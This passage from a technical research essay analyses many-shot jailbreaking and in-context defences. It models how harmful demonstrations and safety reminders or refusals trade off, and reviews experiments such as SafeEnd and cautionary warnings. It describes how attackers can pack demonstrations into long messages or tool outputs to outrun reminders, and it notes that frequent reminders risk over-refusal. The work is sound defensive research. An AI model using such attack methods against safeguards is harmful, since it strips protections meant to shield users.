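The following results are again new derivations, not findings from the cited papers. If s is larger than t, the demonstrations eventually win at any constant rate, because a higher ρ only multiplies a term that grows more slowly. If t is larger than s, the reminders eventually win at any rate above zero. If the exponents are equal, the reminders win when the rate exceeds

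ρ* = (γ/r)^(1/s).

When s = 1, γ equals d, so this is the original threshold. When γ = 1, r = 4 and s = 0.5, the threshold is (1/4)², or one reminder per 16 demonstrations.

Even if reminders eventually outweigh the demonstrations, the unwanted behaviour may be favoured for a while first. Suppose a is 6, the evidence from demonstrations grows as √N, and reminders keep their full weight of 4 nats, so that t is 1. If we treat the reminders as spread smoothly, one reminder per 200 demonstrations leaves the unwanted behaviour favoured from about 49 demonstrations to about 1,850, after which the reminders outweigh the evidence. Preventing this temporary failure requires more than one reminder per 96 demonstrations.

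If the effects of the demonstrations and the reminders both grow logarithmically, the rate of reminders doesn't determine which is stronger in the long run. The log odds are then −a + γ ln N − r ln(ρN), where the reminder rate ρ contributes only a constant. With γ = 2 and r = 1, raising the rate from one reminder per ten demonstrations to one per demonstration delays the crossover from about 40 demonstrations to about 400 but doesn't prevent it. With r = 4 and the same γ, the reminders would eventually outweigh the demonstrations, however low their rate.

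These formulas assume that each kind of evidence loses weight only when it is itself repeated. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, the discount depends on how many examples the context contains. They tested it only with examples that all supported the same behavior, but one can extend it to a mixture by counting each refusal example as k adversarial demonstrations and discounting all the examples equally. The shared discount then cancels, and the threshold is 1/k whatever the exponent. If k is 4, a developer needs one refusal example per four demonstrations, compared with one per 16 if each side has its own discount. One can't determine which version is right by fitting them only to contexts full of harmful examples.

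### The model's own replies as reminders

Some reminders arise in a conversation without software inserting them. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal stays in the context and makes further refusals more likely. Wolf and colleagues analyse this in Theorem 3. The user's messages again favour the ill-behaved component of the model, but the model's replies favour the well-behaved component because they come from it.

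Let n be the number of replies and Aᵢ the number of sentences in the ith reply. The other symbols have the same meanings as in Theorem 2. The theorem guarantees that a user can misalign the model with messages totalling

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + sum over replies of [(β′/β) × Aᵢ + (σ/β) × √(nAᵢ/δ)] + n

sentences. The first term is the length needed with no replies. The terms in square brackets treat each reply much as Theorem 2 treats an aligning prompt, and the final n allows one extra sentence per turn.

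Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama 2 give a β′/β of 1.5. With the other values from the earlier example and ten model replies of five sentences each, the guaranteed total is about 166 sentences, compared with about 2 in a single message. Of these, 75 offset the average evidence in the replies, 79 are the margin for strong replies, and the rest cover the amount needed at the start and the extra sentence per turn.

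Apart from the margins, this is the threshold rate in another form. Here β corresponds to d and β′ to r, so the threshold is β/β′, or two sentences of reply for every three of attack. Like Theorems 1 and 2, this theorem gives only an upper bound on the attack length, so it doesn't prove that a model is safe when its replies exceed this ratio.

The model's replies are also less dependable than reminders from software, because they can start to favour the unwanted behaviour. In the mixture, the chance that the next reply comes from the ill-behaved component equals that component's current weight. If the weight is 1%, the reply will probably be good and lower the weight further. But a single bad sentence, at 20 nats, would raise it to almost 100%. The replies would then be evidence for the unwanted behaviour, and the user would need little or no further effort. This reversal follows from Bayes'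 rule, but Theorem 3 does not cover it because the theorem assumes that every reply is good.

A model's replies depend on how it is behaving, which makes them strong evidence but also means that bad replies can count against it. A software reminder is the same whatever the model does. This limits what a Bayesian can learn from it, but it also means that one bad reply doesn't make the next reminder a bad example.

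Frequent replies also make it harder for reminders to hold indefinitely. If a user keeps the chance of a bad reply at 1% in every turn, the chance of at least one bad reply reaches 50% after 69 turns. When reminders come at exactly the threshold rate, the risk per reply stays constant, so a bad reply eventually occurs. Above that rate, the risk per reply keeps shrinking, so the total risk can remain small.

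The timing of the first reminder affects that total. Suppose a model replies after each demonstration and gets one reminder per ten demonstrations. Using the figures from the first table and ignoring the evidence in the replies themselves, the chance of ever getting a bad reply is about 10% if the reminder comes after each group of ten, and about 0.2% if it comes before each group.

### Who controls the rate?

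A schedule based on turns lets the user partly control the rate. If the threshold is one reminder per 20 demonstrations of 350 tokens each, a message of more than 7,000 tokens can hold more demonstrations than one reminder per turn can outweigh. Agents face the same problem without a hostile user, because a single tool call can return a document of 50,000 tokens, enough for over 140 demonstrations.

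Turn-based schedules are still common in tools and experiments. Pydantic's tool counts requests, and *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026) tested a safety instruction repeated every five turns. It also tested a monitor that repeats the instruction when the conversation drifts too far from it. On all four models, safety rates with the monitor were within five percentage points of those with the fixed schedule. A monitor could in principle respond to a sudden run of harmful text, but it would have to check within long messages as well as between them.

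If reminders are scheduled by tokens, one every 3,500 tokens means one per ten demonstrations of 350 tokens, however the user divides them into messages. A user could still fit more demonstrations between reminders by making them shorter. The reminder rate stays above the threshold only if the gap between reminders is less than rℓ/d tokens, where ℓ is the length of a demonstration. That limit is 7,000 tokens when ℓ is 350 and 1,000 when ℓ is 50, if the shorter demonstrations carry as much evidence. They probably carry less, given Xie and colleagues' finding that longer examples identify a concept better. A careful developer would therefore base the schedule on the most evidence per token that an attacker can supply, not on a typical demonstration.

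A token-based schedule has to put some reminders inside long messages, which could corrupt a document the user wants translated or a program the user wants checked. Splitting long messages into parts, with a reminder between them, would keep the same rate and make it easier to separate the developer's text from the user's.

### What frequent reminders cost

Reminders use few tokens if they keep their weight. One 50-token reminder per ten demonstrations of 350 tokens each takes up 1.4% of the context, or about 14,000 tokens in a full window of a million. If r falls to 1 nat, a developer needs more than one reminder per five demonstrations, and the reminders' share rises to about 3%. If r keeps falling with every repetition, no fixed share is enough.

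Reminders could also make a model too cautious. An ordinary conversation contains no adversarial demonstrations to offset them, so each reminder further lowers the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour. This would be harmless if the model had only two concepts, but a real model might also give weight to a third, such as "an assistant that refuses anything sensitive", and frequent safety warnings could be evidence for it. They might also suggest that the user is hostile.

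In one test, a single safety reminder interfered little with harmless tool calls. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) added a one-line reminder to 32 harmless situations in which Qwen3-14B was about to call a tool. The model still made a call in every case and chose the same function in 94% of them. The study concludes that developers can leave such a reminder on all the time. But it didn't test hundreds of reminders accumulating in a long context, and 32 cases are too few to detect rare refusals.

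Some developers limit how many times a reminder is repeated because they expect models to start ignoring it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that sends some reminders only once per run and others at most two or three times. Most of these reminders concern unfinished tasks and failed tool calls, where a few attempts may be enough. If safety reminders were limited in the same way, they would stop after a fixed number, and the crossover point would return if the opposing evidence kept growing.

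## What happens when opposing demonstrations are mixed in one context?

Suppose a context contains 70 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and 30 of it refusing them, with the refusals acting as reminders. In the log-odds sum, the examples are evidence for two competing concepts, a harmful assistant and a safe one, and one eventually outweighs the other. A model could instead estimate that the assistant complies about 70% of the time, or it could learn from the order of the examples when to comply. A constant rate of reminders would have a different effect in each case.

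### Three ways to learn from a mixture

A two-concept learner becomes more certain as the context grows, even though the examples stay mixed. If every example provides 0.2 nats of evidence, 70 compliant examples outweigh 30 refusals by 8 nats, and by 80 nats in a context ten times as long with the same mix. If each refusal provides 0.6 nats instead, the refusals outweigh the compliant examples by 4 nats in the shorter context and 40 in the longer one. Each concept has to allow for some exceptions, because otherwise a single refusal would rule out the harmful assistant concept.

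A rate estimator treats the share of compliant replies as an unknown number, like the bias of a coin. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use this model to explain how language models learn a changed label from examples. The prior has two parameters, α and β, which work like α compliant replies and β refusals seen before the context begins. (They are unrelated to the earlier uses of these letters.) After n examples, of which x are compliant, the estimated chance of compliance is

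(α + x)/(α + β + n).

The table compares the two learners when 70% of the examples are compliant. Both start at 1%, which for the rate estimator means α = 1 and β = 99. The figures for the two-concept learner are the probabilities it assigns to the harmful concept.

| Examples | Two concepts, equal evidence | Two concepts, refusals three times as strong | Rate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
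| 10 | 2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.02% | 36% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 64% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 69% |

The rate estimator converges to 70%. A stronger prior slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit. With α = 10 and β = 990, the estimator needs 1,000 examples to reach 36%, instead of 100 examples.

A sequence learner also uses the order of the examples. If they come in rounds of seven compliant replies followed by three refusals, compliance follows a compliant reply six times out of seven and a refusal one time in three. A learner that uses only the previous reply would predict compliance at those rates. One that uses the previous three replies would learn that compliance always follows three refusals in a row, so a context ending with three refusals would make compliance more likely. If the examples are in random order, earlier replies don't help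 predict the next one, and the sequence learner predicts 70% compliance, as the rate estimator does.

### What a constant rate of reminders would achieve

For the two-concept learner, reminders hold indefinitely above the threshold rate, d/r. For the rate estimator, they only determine the level at which compliance settles. If each refusal counts as much as k adversarial demonstrations, and there are ρ refusals per demonstration, the formula above gives a long-run compliance rate of

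1/(1 + kρ).

With the earlier figures of 0.2 nats per demonstration and 4 nats per reminder, k is 20. One refusal per 20 demonstrations, the threshold rate, then leads to 50% compliance. One per ten leads to 33%, and one per demonstration leads to about 5%. Reducing compliance to 1% would take about five refusals per demonstration. If the number of refusals is fixed, compliance still approaches 100% as demonstrations accumulate.

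A developer would probably not accept a 33% chance of a harmful answer, because an attacker who asks three times has a 70% chance of getting at least one if the attempts are independent. Reminders at twice the threshold rate would therefore be a lasting defence for one kind of learner but a poor one for the other.

Frequent reminders could even be harmful for the sequence learner. If one refusal comes after every ten adversarial demonstrations, the next example always shows the assistant complying. A learner that starts with α = β = 1 and sees this happen 20 times estimates the chance of compliance after a refusal at 21/22, or about 95%. Each further reminder followed by compliance raises that estimate. Irregular spacing would remove the cycle, but most refusals would still be followed by compliance because most of the examples are compliant.

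### Several tasks learned at once

Experiments with harmless tasks suggest that language models can behave like rate estimators. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks. In one set, the four tasks were to add two numbers and write the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. Each prompt contained 20 examples of every task in random order, followed by a question that didn't say which task to perform.

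In all four sets of tasks, every model typically gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. The probabilities didn't exactly match each task's share of the examples. In one addition prompt, each of the four tasks supplied a quarter of the examples, but Llama-3 70B gave their answers probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

Uneven mixtures are a better test, because a learner that chooses one task should strongly favour the most common one. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes 60 examples of six tasks, with half from one task and a tenth from each of the others. The larger models gave each task's answer a probability close to that task's share of the examples. If the same holds for harmful and safe replies, reminders at a constant rate would reduce harmful compliance but not eliminate it.

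The researchers also trained a small transformer, with about 86 million parameters, on prompts that each contained examples of only one task, then tested it on prompts that mixed two. Its output probabilities roughly followed the mixing ratio. This is hard to explain as a strict Bayesian choice between the training tasks, since none of them alone could have produced a mixed prompt.

Averaging is a more natural explanation. Xiong and colleagues proved that a seven-layer transformer can identify the task behind each example, average the results, and use that average to weight its predictions. This procedure estimates the rate of each task without a prior. They also found signs of averaging inside Llama-3 8B. When a prompt mixed tasks, the activations that represent the task lay between those for the separate tasks, and their position depended on the mixture. Inserting an average of the separate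 activations also produced mixed predictions, but with more irrelevant answers, so averaging doesn't explain the whole effect.

Even when a model's probabilities are split between tasks, it tends to continue with a single task once it has generated the first token. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". A model with a 33% chance of complying would therefore probably refuse fully in two replies out of three and comply fully in the other.

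In these tasks, unlike in safety, the models had little reason to strongly prefer one answer before seeing the examples. The main experiments also used only 60 to 80 examples and did not test whether the probabilities stay the same as a mixed context grows, which is where the rate estimator and the two-concept learner differ most.

### Flipped labels and conflicting examples

Enough examples in context can override a model's strong tendency from training. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on financial sentences whose labels they had rotated, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". The model was much less accurate than with ordinary labels when it had few examples, but its accuracy approached the ordinary level when it had many. As examples were added, its confidence fell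 at first, then rose sharply and levelled off.

A two-concept learner and a rate estimator would both show this dip. Near the crossover point, the two-concept learner would give the old and new rules similar weight, and the rate estimator's estimate would pass through 50% as it moved from one rule to the other. Agarwal and colleagues rotated every label, so their experiment can't distinguish between these learners.

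A small minority of conflicting examples can also have a large effect. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks that the models could do only by learning from examples. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. The researchers then changed a single example to follow a different rule.

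Changing one example to support a different rule reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell with eight examples, even though seven supported the correct rule. A learner that gave all eight equal weight and chose the likelier rule would have lost no accuracy. On the arithmetic task, most of the answers that the changed example turned from correct to wrong followed the minority rule (81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B).

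Jiao and colleagues found that the models represented both rules in their early and middle layers and settled on an answer only in the late layers. In one test, a model gave the correct rule a probability of 53% when all the examples agreed. With one conflicting example, it gave the correct rule 39% and the conflicting rule 22%. When the researchers disabled a few of the attention components involved, performance improved by more than 10%.

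If refusals work in the same way, a few of them could have disproportionate influence, but so could a few adversarial demonstrations in a context full of reminders. The size of the effect also depended on which example the researchers changed, even though every example carried the same information. Neither the two-concept learner nor the rate estimator can explain this, because both ignore order.

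Order matters in larger mixtures too. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B examples of two simple tasks and of a third task that combined them. Accuracy differed drastically depending on whether the examples were shuffled or grouped by task, and on the order of the groups. Agarwal and colleagues report that order can affect results even with many examples. A test that puts all the refusals in one block may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of refusals scattered through a context.

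### Refusals as a defence

Adding examples of refusals to a prompt is known as in-context defence. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed it together with an analysis based on two pure concepts. Like Wolf and colleagues, they treat a model as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one. Each example favours the distribution it came from by more than Δ nats. The number of harmful demonstrations that is enough to misalign the model then has almost the same form as in Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1:

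(1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here ε is the remaining distance from the harmful distribution's level. The same formula, with 1 − λ in place of λ, gives a number of refusals that is enough to bring the model within ε of the safe level. If λ is 0.001, Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, ten harmful demonstrations are enough to misalign the model, while three refusals are enough to make it safer. Fewer refusals are enough because the model already favours the safe distribution.

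The theorem covers harmful demonstrations and refusals separately, so it doesn't apply to a context that contains both. If every example carried exactly Δ nats, the threshold would be one refusal per demonstration. Wei and colleagues also assume that the probability of an answer to a request, under either distribution, doesn't depend on earlier conversation. This assumption excludes sequence learners, for which a refusal can change the meaning of what follows.

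Refusals worked well against some attacks that contain no demonstrations. Against one such attack on Vicuna-7B, a single refusal reduced the success rate from 60% to 12%, and two reduced it to 4%. A written safety reminder in the system message reduced it only to 39%. Neither method helped much against another attack on the same model, where the success rate fell from 59% to 50% with the written reminder, 51% with one refusal and 48% with two. The refusals barely affected scores on ordinary language tasks.

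Wei and colleagues then put refusals and harmful demonstrations in the same context, with all the refusals first. The table shows the attack success rates for Vicuna-7B.

| Refusals | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

With ten harmful demonstrations, the first refusal lowered the log odds of success by about 1.5 nats and the second by only 0.1. With five, the reductions were about 0.3 and 0.1. The weight of a refusal, r, was therefore far from constant, and the second refusal added less than the first in every column. Without a defence, going from five to ten harmful demonstrations raised the log odds by 2.1 nats, or about 0.4 per demonstration. At that rate, the first refusal offset nearly four of the ten demonstrations and the second offset less than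 one.

Anil and colleagues tested in-context defence on Claude 2.0 with much longer attacks. They collected 20 refusals from the model, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 before attacks of 8 to 205 demonstrations. The refusals slightly reduced the success rate at every length. At 205 demonstrations, it fell from 61% to 54%, a drop of about 0.3 nats, or 0.014 per refusal.

Despite this small effect, each refusal may have offset roughly one harmful demonstration. In the same paper's tests on deception, each demonstration between the 128th and the 205th also added only about 0.01 nats. A one-to-one offset would fit a model that gives all examples less weight as the context gets longer, and would put the threshold at around one refusal per demonstration. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different success rates without a defence.

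Anil and colleagues also considered adding more refusals as the attack grows, which is close to a constant rate of reminders. They accepted that this might work, but called a defence that must change with the scale of the attack impractical, and didn't test it. This objection seems weaker for software that inserts reminders by token count, since the number rises automatically. A more serious problem is that at one refusal per demonstration, the refusals would fill about half the context.

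Chen and colleagues also found a small effect in a 2026 comparison. They compared their single closing demonstration with a baseline of ten refusals. The table gives the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, ten refusals | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
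| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues say these attacks used 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give the same 63.5% for Llama with 64. The context therefore held ten refusals, or one for every three to six demonstrations. On HarmBench, these refusals lowered Llama's log odds by 0.35 nats, much less than one refusal did against ten demonstrations on Vicuna.

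None of these experiments is known to have interleaved the refusals with the attack. Wei and colleagues put the refusals in a block at the start, as did Anil and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say only that they inserted them into the prompt. A block at the start contains a fixed number of reminders, and all the adversarial demonstrations come after it. The weak results are therefore evidence about refusals placed before the attack, and refusals that recur throughout a context might work better or worse.

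### When a refusal signals compliance

Interleaving could make refusals less effective if a model learns that the assistant doesn't stick to them. Dai and Patel review an earlier study in which corrected refusals inside adversarial demonstrations helped strengthen an attack. The two-concept learner and the rate estimator don't predict this result, since both would count each refusal as evidence for safety. A sequence learner does predict it, because compliance follows the refusal in every such example and the learner would come to treat a refusal as a sign of compliance.

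A developer's reminders might have the same meaning if a long run of harmful replies follows each one. The attacker would then not need to write any refusals, because the software's reminders would take their place. However, a model may not treat a reminder in the system role like a refusal written by an attacker. An experiment could check this by comparing reminders that the assistant obeys for several turns with reminders that it ignores immediately, with the number and spacing of reminders held constant.

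### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel come closest to testing rate and length together, but they use harmless demonstrations instead of refusals. They mixed demonstrations of an assistant answering ordinary requests with demonstrations of it answering harmful ones. They used between 4 and 128 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. The harmful share made a difference in all four models, although the effect in GPT-OSS-20B was small. It would have made no difference if the models had learned only that the assistant complies.

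In a second experiment, they kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Their statistical model for the log odds of harmful compliance is

β₀ + β₁ ln(H + 1) + β₂ ln(B + 1),

where H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless demonstrations reduce harmful compliance.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of harmless demonstrations |
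|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | reduce harmful compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | reduce harmful compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | no significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | slightly increase harmful compliance |

For Gemma, having ten times as many harmless demonstrations lowers the log odds of compliance by a little under 0.5 nats, which would reduce a 50% compliance rate to about 39%. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, even when they are unrelated to safety. If so, everyday conversation acts as a weak reminder in some models.

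Training affects what a model learns from these examples. Harmless demonstrations increased harmful compliance in a version of OLMo that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation. Developers therefore can't assume that a demonstration will count as evidence for the same concept in every model.

The models could also learn the form of a reply separately from its content. When Dai and Patel started every demonstrated answer with the same fixed phrase, some models copied the phrase but still refused, while others complied without copying it. Refusals used as reminders might similarly teach a model to repeat their wording without making the model any safer.

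The statistical model can't show whether a constant share of harmless demonstrations would remain effective indefinitely, because when both effects are logarithmic, the share only shifts the starting point. By default, the harmless demonstrations came first and the harmful ones last. When the researchers changed the order, they found a strong bias towards recent examples, so part of the measured effect depends on the order.

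### Rate and length together

No published study appears to systematically vary both the rate of reminders and the length of the context. Wei and colleagues' results include one pair of contexts with the same ratio of refusals to harmful demonstrations. The attack success rate was 38% with one refusal and five harmful demonstrations, and 56% with two refusals and ten harmful demonstrations. Doubling both raised the log odds of a successful attack by about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats when the harmful demonstrations doubled in a context without refusals.

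At one refusal per five demonstrations, the reminders slowed the attack on Vicuna-7B but didn't stop it. A two-concept learner below its threshold would show this rise in attack success, and so would a rate estimator whose estimate hasn't yet settled. Extending the same mixture to hundreds of examples would help distinguish the two explanations. Interleaving the refusals in some runs and grouping them in others would show whether the model learns from their order.

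## Does it matter where a reminder is placed?

Wei and colleagues put the refusals they used as reminders in a block before the harmful demonstrations, as did Anil and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used a single refusal example, in which a user asks how to get past security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. They tried it at the start of the context, in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and at the end, after the question the attacker wants answered. Their defence, SafeEnd, uses the last position.

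The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Crescendo is an attack that moves a conversation towards harmful requests over several turns.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
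| End | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first column, the same example takes away about 0.2 nats when placed at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 at the end. At the end, it also kept working as the attack grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations. The attack's success rate was never higher than 4.2% for Llama, 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, or 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

### Why order must matter

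The log-odds sum and the rate estimator both ignore order, so they predict the same success rate wherever the refusal is placed, both for each request and on average. The measured log odds differ by about 3.5 nats between a refusal at the start and one at the end, and neither method can produce that difference.

Moving the refusal to the end brings it closer to the reply but also puts it after the question. Only the comparison between the start and the middle isolates the order of the examples, and that difference is 0.6 to 0.9 nats across the four columns. The larger drop from the middle to the end could come from recency or from the position after the question. Placing a refusal directly before the question would separate the two, but Chen and colleagues tested only the three positions in the table.

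### What is the model answering?

With SafeEnd, the context ends with a request that the assistant has already refused. The model's reply could address the attacker's question, the request in the example, or neither. The attack success rate counts replies that LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, labels unsafe. A second refusal of the example's request, or a confused reply, would therefore count as a success for the defence.

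The results on multi-turn attacks are somewhat suspicious. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of Crescendo and a similar attack, X-teaming, to 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model, attack and benchmark, including one where GPT-4o had complied every time. These attacks rely on the model continuing a line of conversation, which an unrelated request at the end may simply interrupt.

On the other hand, the models answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 78.1 to 77.8, so it wasn't usually answering the example instead of the question. It also didn't just copy the latest reply, since its refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, went from 9.0% to 9.2%.

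A mathematics problem followed by a refusal about security checks plainly still needs an answer. Harmful questions could still be different, because when two harmful requests come before one refusal, a model could treat the refusal as covering both. Finding out how often this happens would require reading the replies.

### Problems with the baselines and the theory

The undefended success rates are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues give 39.5% for Qwen with 32 demonstrations in their main table, but in their test of longer attacks Qwen starts at 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and reaches 39.5% only with 256. They report 63.5% for Llama with both 32 and 64 demonstrations, which is also its highest rate. The main table may therefore show each model's highest rate instead of its rate with 32 demonstrations. If Llama's real rate with 32 was lower than 63.5%, the refusal at the start may have lowered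 the success rate even less than it seems to. The ranking of the three positions doesn't depend on this baseline.

The contexts also seem to have been short. For the models whose prompt lengths Chen and colleagues list, the average prompt is between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, while Anil and colleagues used prompts of nearly 70,000. The position test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a reminder tens of thousands of tokens from the reply.

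To explain SafeEnd, Chen and colleagues use a version of the gradient-descent account, in which each harmful demonstration shifts the model's internal activations for the question. Their formula for the total shift is

shift ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of the pushes from N demonstrations),

where η is the step size. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average. If every demonstration pushes equally hard in the same direction, 256 of them push no further than one. Yet the researchers describe the shift as cumulative, and they observed the activations moving steadily as they went from 1 to 16 demonstrations.

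The formula then adds the refusal's shift as a separate term. Since the harmful term is an average that doesn't grow, a constant refusal term can offset it at any length. The formula gives SafeEnd this advantage by assumption, and it doesn't explain why longer attacks usually work better.

The formula also has no term for position, so it predicts the same result whether refusals are placed at the start, in the middle or at the end. It places the effect in the activations at the question, but text after the question can't change those, because each token draws only on earlier ones. Refusals before the question could change them, but had much less effect. SafeEnd must therefore work through later activations, from which the model generates its reply.

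The claim that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples comes from *Safety at One Shot*, which studied models that had lost their safety behaviour through harmful fine-tuning. Training on one safety example restored that behaviour, however many harmful examples the fine-tuning had used. But that training changed the model's weights over several passes, so the result doesn't show that a model reading the same example once in its context would be affected to a comparable degree.

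None of the four attacks in the study was built to defeat SafeEnd. Crescendo and X-teaming adapt to the model's replies, but an attacker who knows that the same refusal always comes last could try to make the model disregard it. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

### Warnings before and after the attack

The written warnings that Anil and colleagues tested on Claude 2.0 avoid the uncertainty about which request the model is answering. Their cautionary warning defence puts a short paragraph before the demonstrations, telling the model that the coming question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse. The defence also adds a sentence after the attacker's question, telling the model to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles. This sentence isn't a new request, so the attacker's question is still the one to answer.

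The researchers used 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 demonstrations. The success rate stayed low at every length. At 205 demonstrations, the fall from 61% to 2% amounts to 4.3 nats. (The main text describes the questions as being about deception, but the appendix says they covered every category of harm.)

Neither warning was tested alone. Refusals at the start had little effect in both studies, so the closing sentence probably caused most of the warnings' combined effect, but an opening instruction could have a stronger effect than an opening example.

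A low success rate up to 205 demonstrations also doesn't show that the warnings would keep working however many demonstrations were added. If the warnings subtract a constant 4.3 nats and the attack gains a little over one nat each time the number of demonstrations doubles, as it did in the deception tests, the success rate would still be low at all the lengths tested but would reach 50% somewhere above 2,000 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues say in their summary that they were still studying how such changes to prompts affect a model's usefulness.

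### A learner that discounts old evidence

Forgetting is one possible reason for the advantage of a late reminder. Suppose that a learner multiplies all the evidence from its context by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, whenever it reads a new demonstration. The evidence from N demonstrations is then

d(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(N−1)) = d(1 − λ^N)/(1 − λ).

This total never exceeds d/(1 − λ), however many demonstrations the context contains. If d is 1 and λ is 0.9, the cap is 10 nats. Suppose a is 6 and doesn't fade, because it comes from the model's weights rather than its context. Without a reminder, the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than the wanted one at the ninth demonstration, and its log odds level off at +4.

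A reminder worth 5 nats keeps its full weight if it always comes last. The log odds of the unwanted behaviour then can't rise above 10 − 6 − 5 = −1. At the start of the context, the same reminder is worth only 5λ^N nats after N demonstrations, which is 1.7 after 10 and 0.2 after 32. There, it delays the crossover from the ninth demonstration to the thirteenth. The next table gives the log odds for each position.

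| Demonstrations | No reminder | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −4.5 |
| 20 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| 32 | +3.7 | +3.5 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| 256 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | −1.0 |

For this learner, a fixed number of reminders can outweigh the evidence at any context length, and one is enough if the software keeps it at the end of the context. Log odds of −1 still mean a 27% chance of the unwanted behaviour, so a developer would want a stronger reminder. A reminder worth 9 nats would reduce the chance to 0.7%.

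If the software leaves reminders where they are and adds new ones at a constant rate, the spacing determines whether the log odds stay below zero. They do with one reminder after every seven demonstrations, but with one after every eight, they eventually rise above zero just before each new reminder. Older reminders add little because their effect fades along with that of the demonstrations around them.

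These results depend on the assumption that *a* doesn't fade. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) use a version in which the learner discounts its whole belief, including the prior. With the same figures, the log odds without a reminder would approach +10, and a final reminder worth 5 nats would leave them at +5. To work at any context length, the reminder would have to outweigh the 10 nats by itself. So it matters whether a long context weakens the effect of safety training or only the effect of earlier text.

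### How quickly would a model have to forget?

Zhang and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models predicted rolls of a loaded die, or numbers drawn from a bell curve, over 100 observations, and the source changed after the fiftieth. A discount below 1 fitted every model better than perfect memory did, and the instruction-tuned versions discounted more. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) also describes models' use of past evidence as exponential decay. But forgetting is sensible when the source changes partway through, as it also did in the coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The tasks also involve no preference as strong as a trained refusal, so they can't show whether such a preference fades.

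The position test gives another estimate of λ. On HarmBench, the effect of the refusal falls from 3.7 nats at the end to 0.9 in the middle, 16 demonstrations earlier, and to 0.2 at the start, another 16 earlier. Both falls correspond to a λ of 0.91 or 0.92, and the AdvBench figures give almost the same values. This calculation is new and relies on the doubtful baseline. It also assumes that the position after the question differs from the others only in being the most recent.

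If λ were 0.92, the demonstrations would reach 90% of their maximum effect after 28 of them, and those beyond the hundredth would add almost nothing to the total. Llama's success rate, which peaked at 64 demonstrations, is roughly consistent with that. But Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations, and in the tests by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0's success rate on deception was still rising between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

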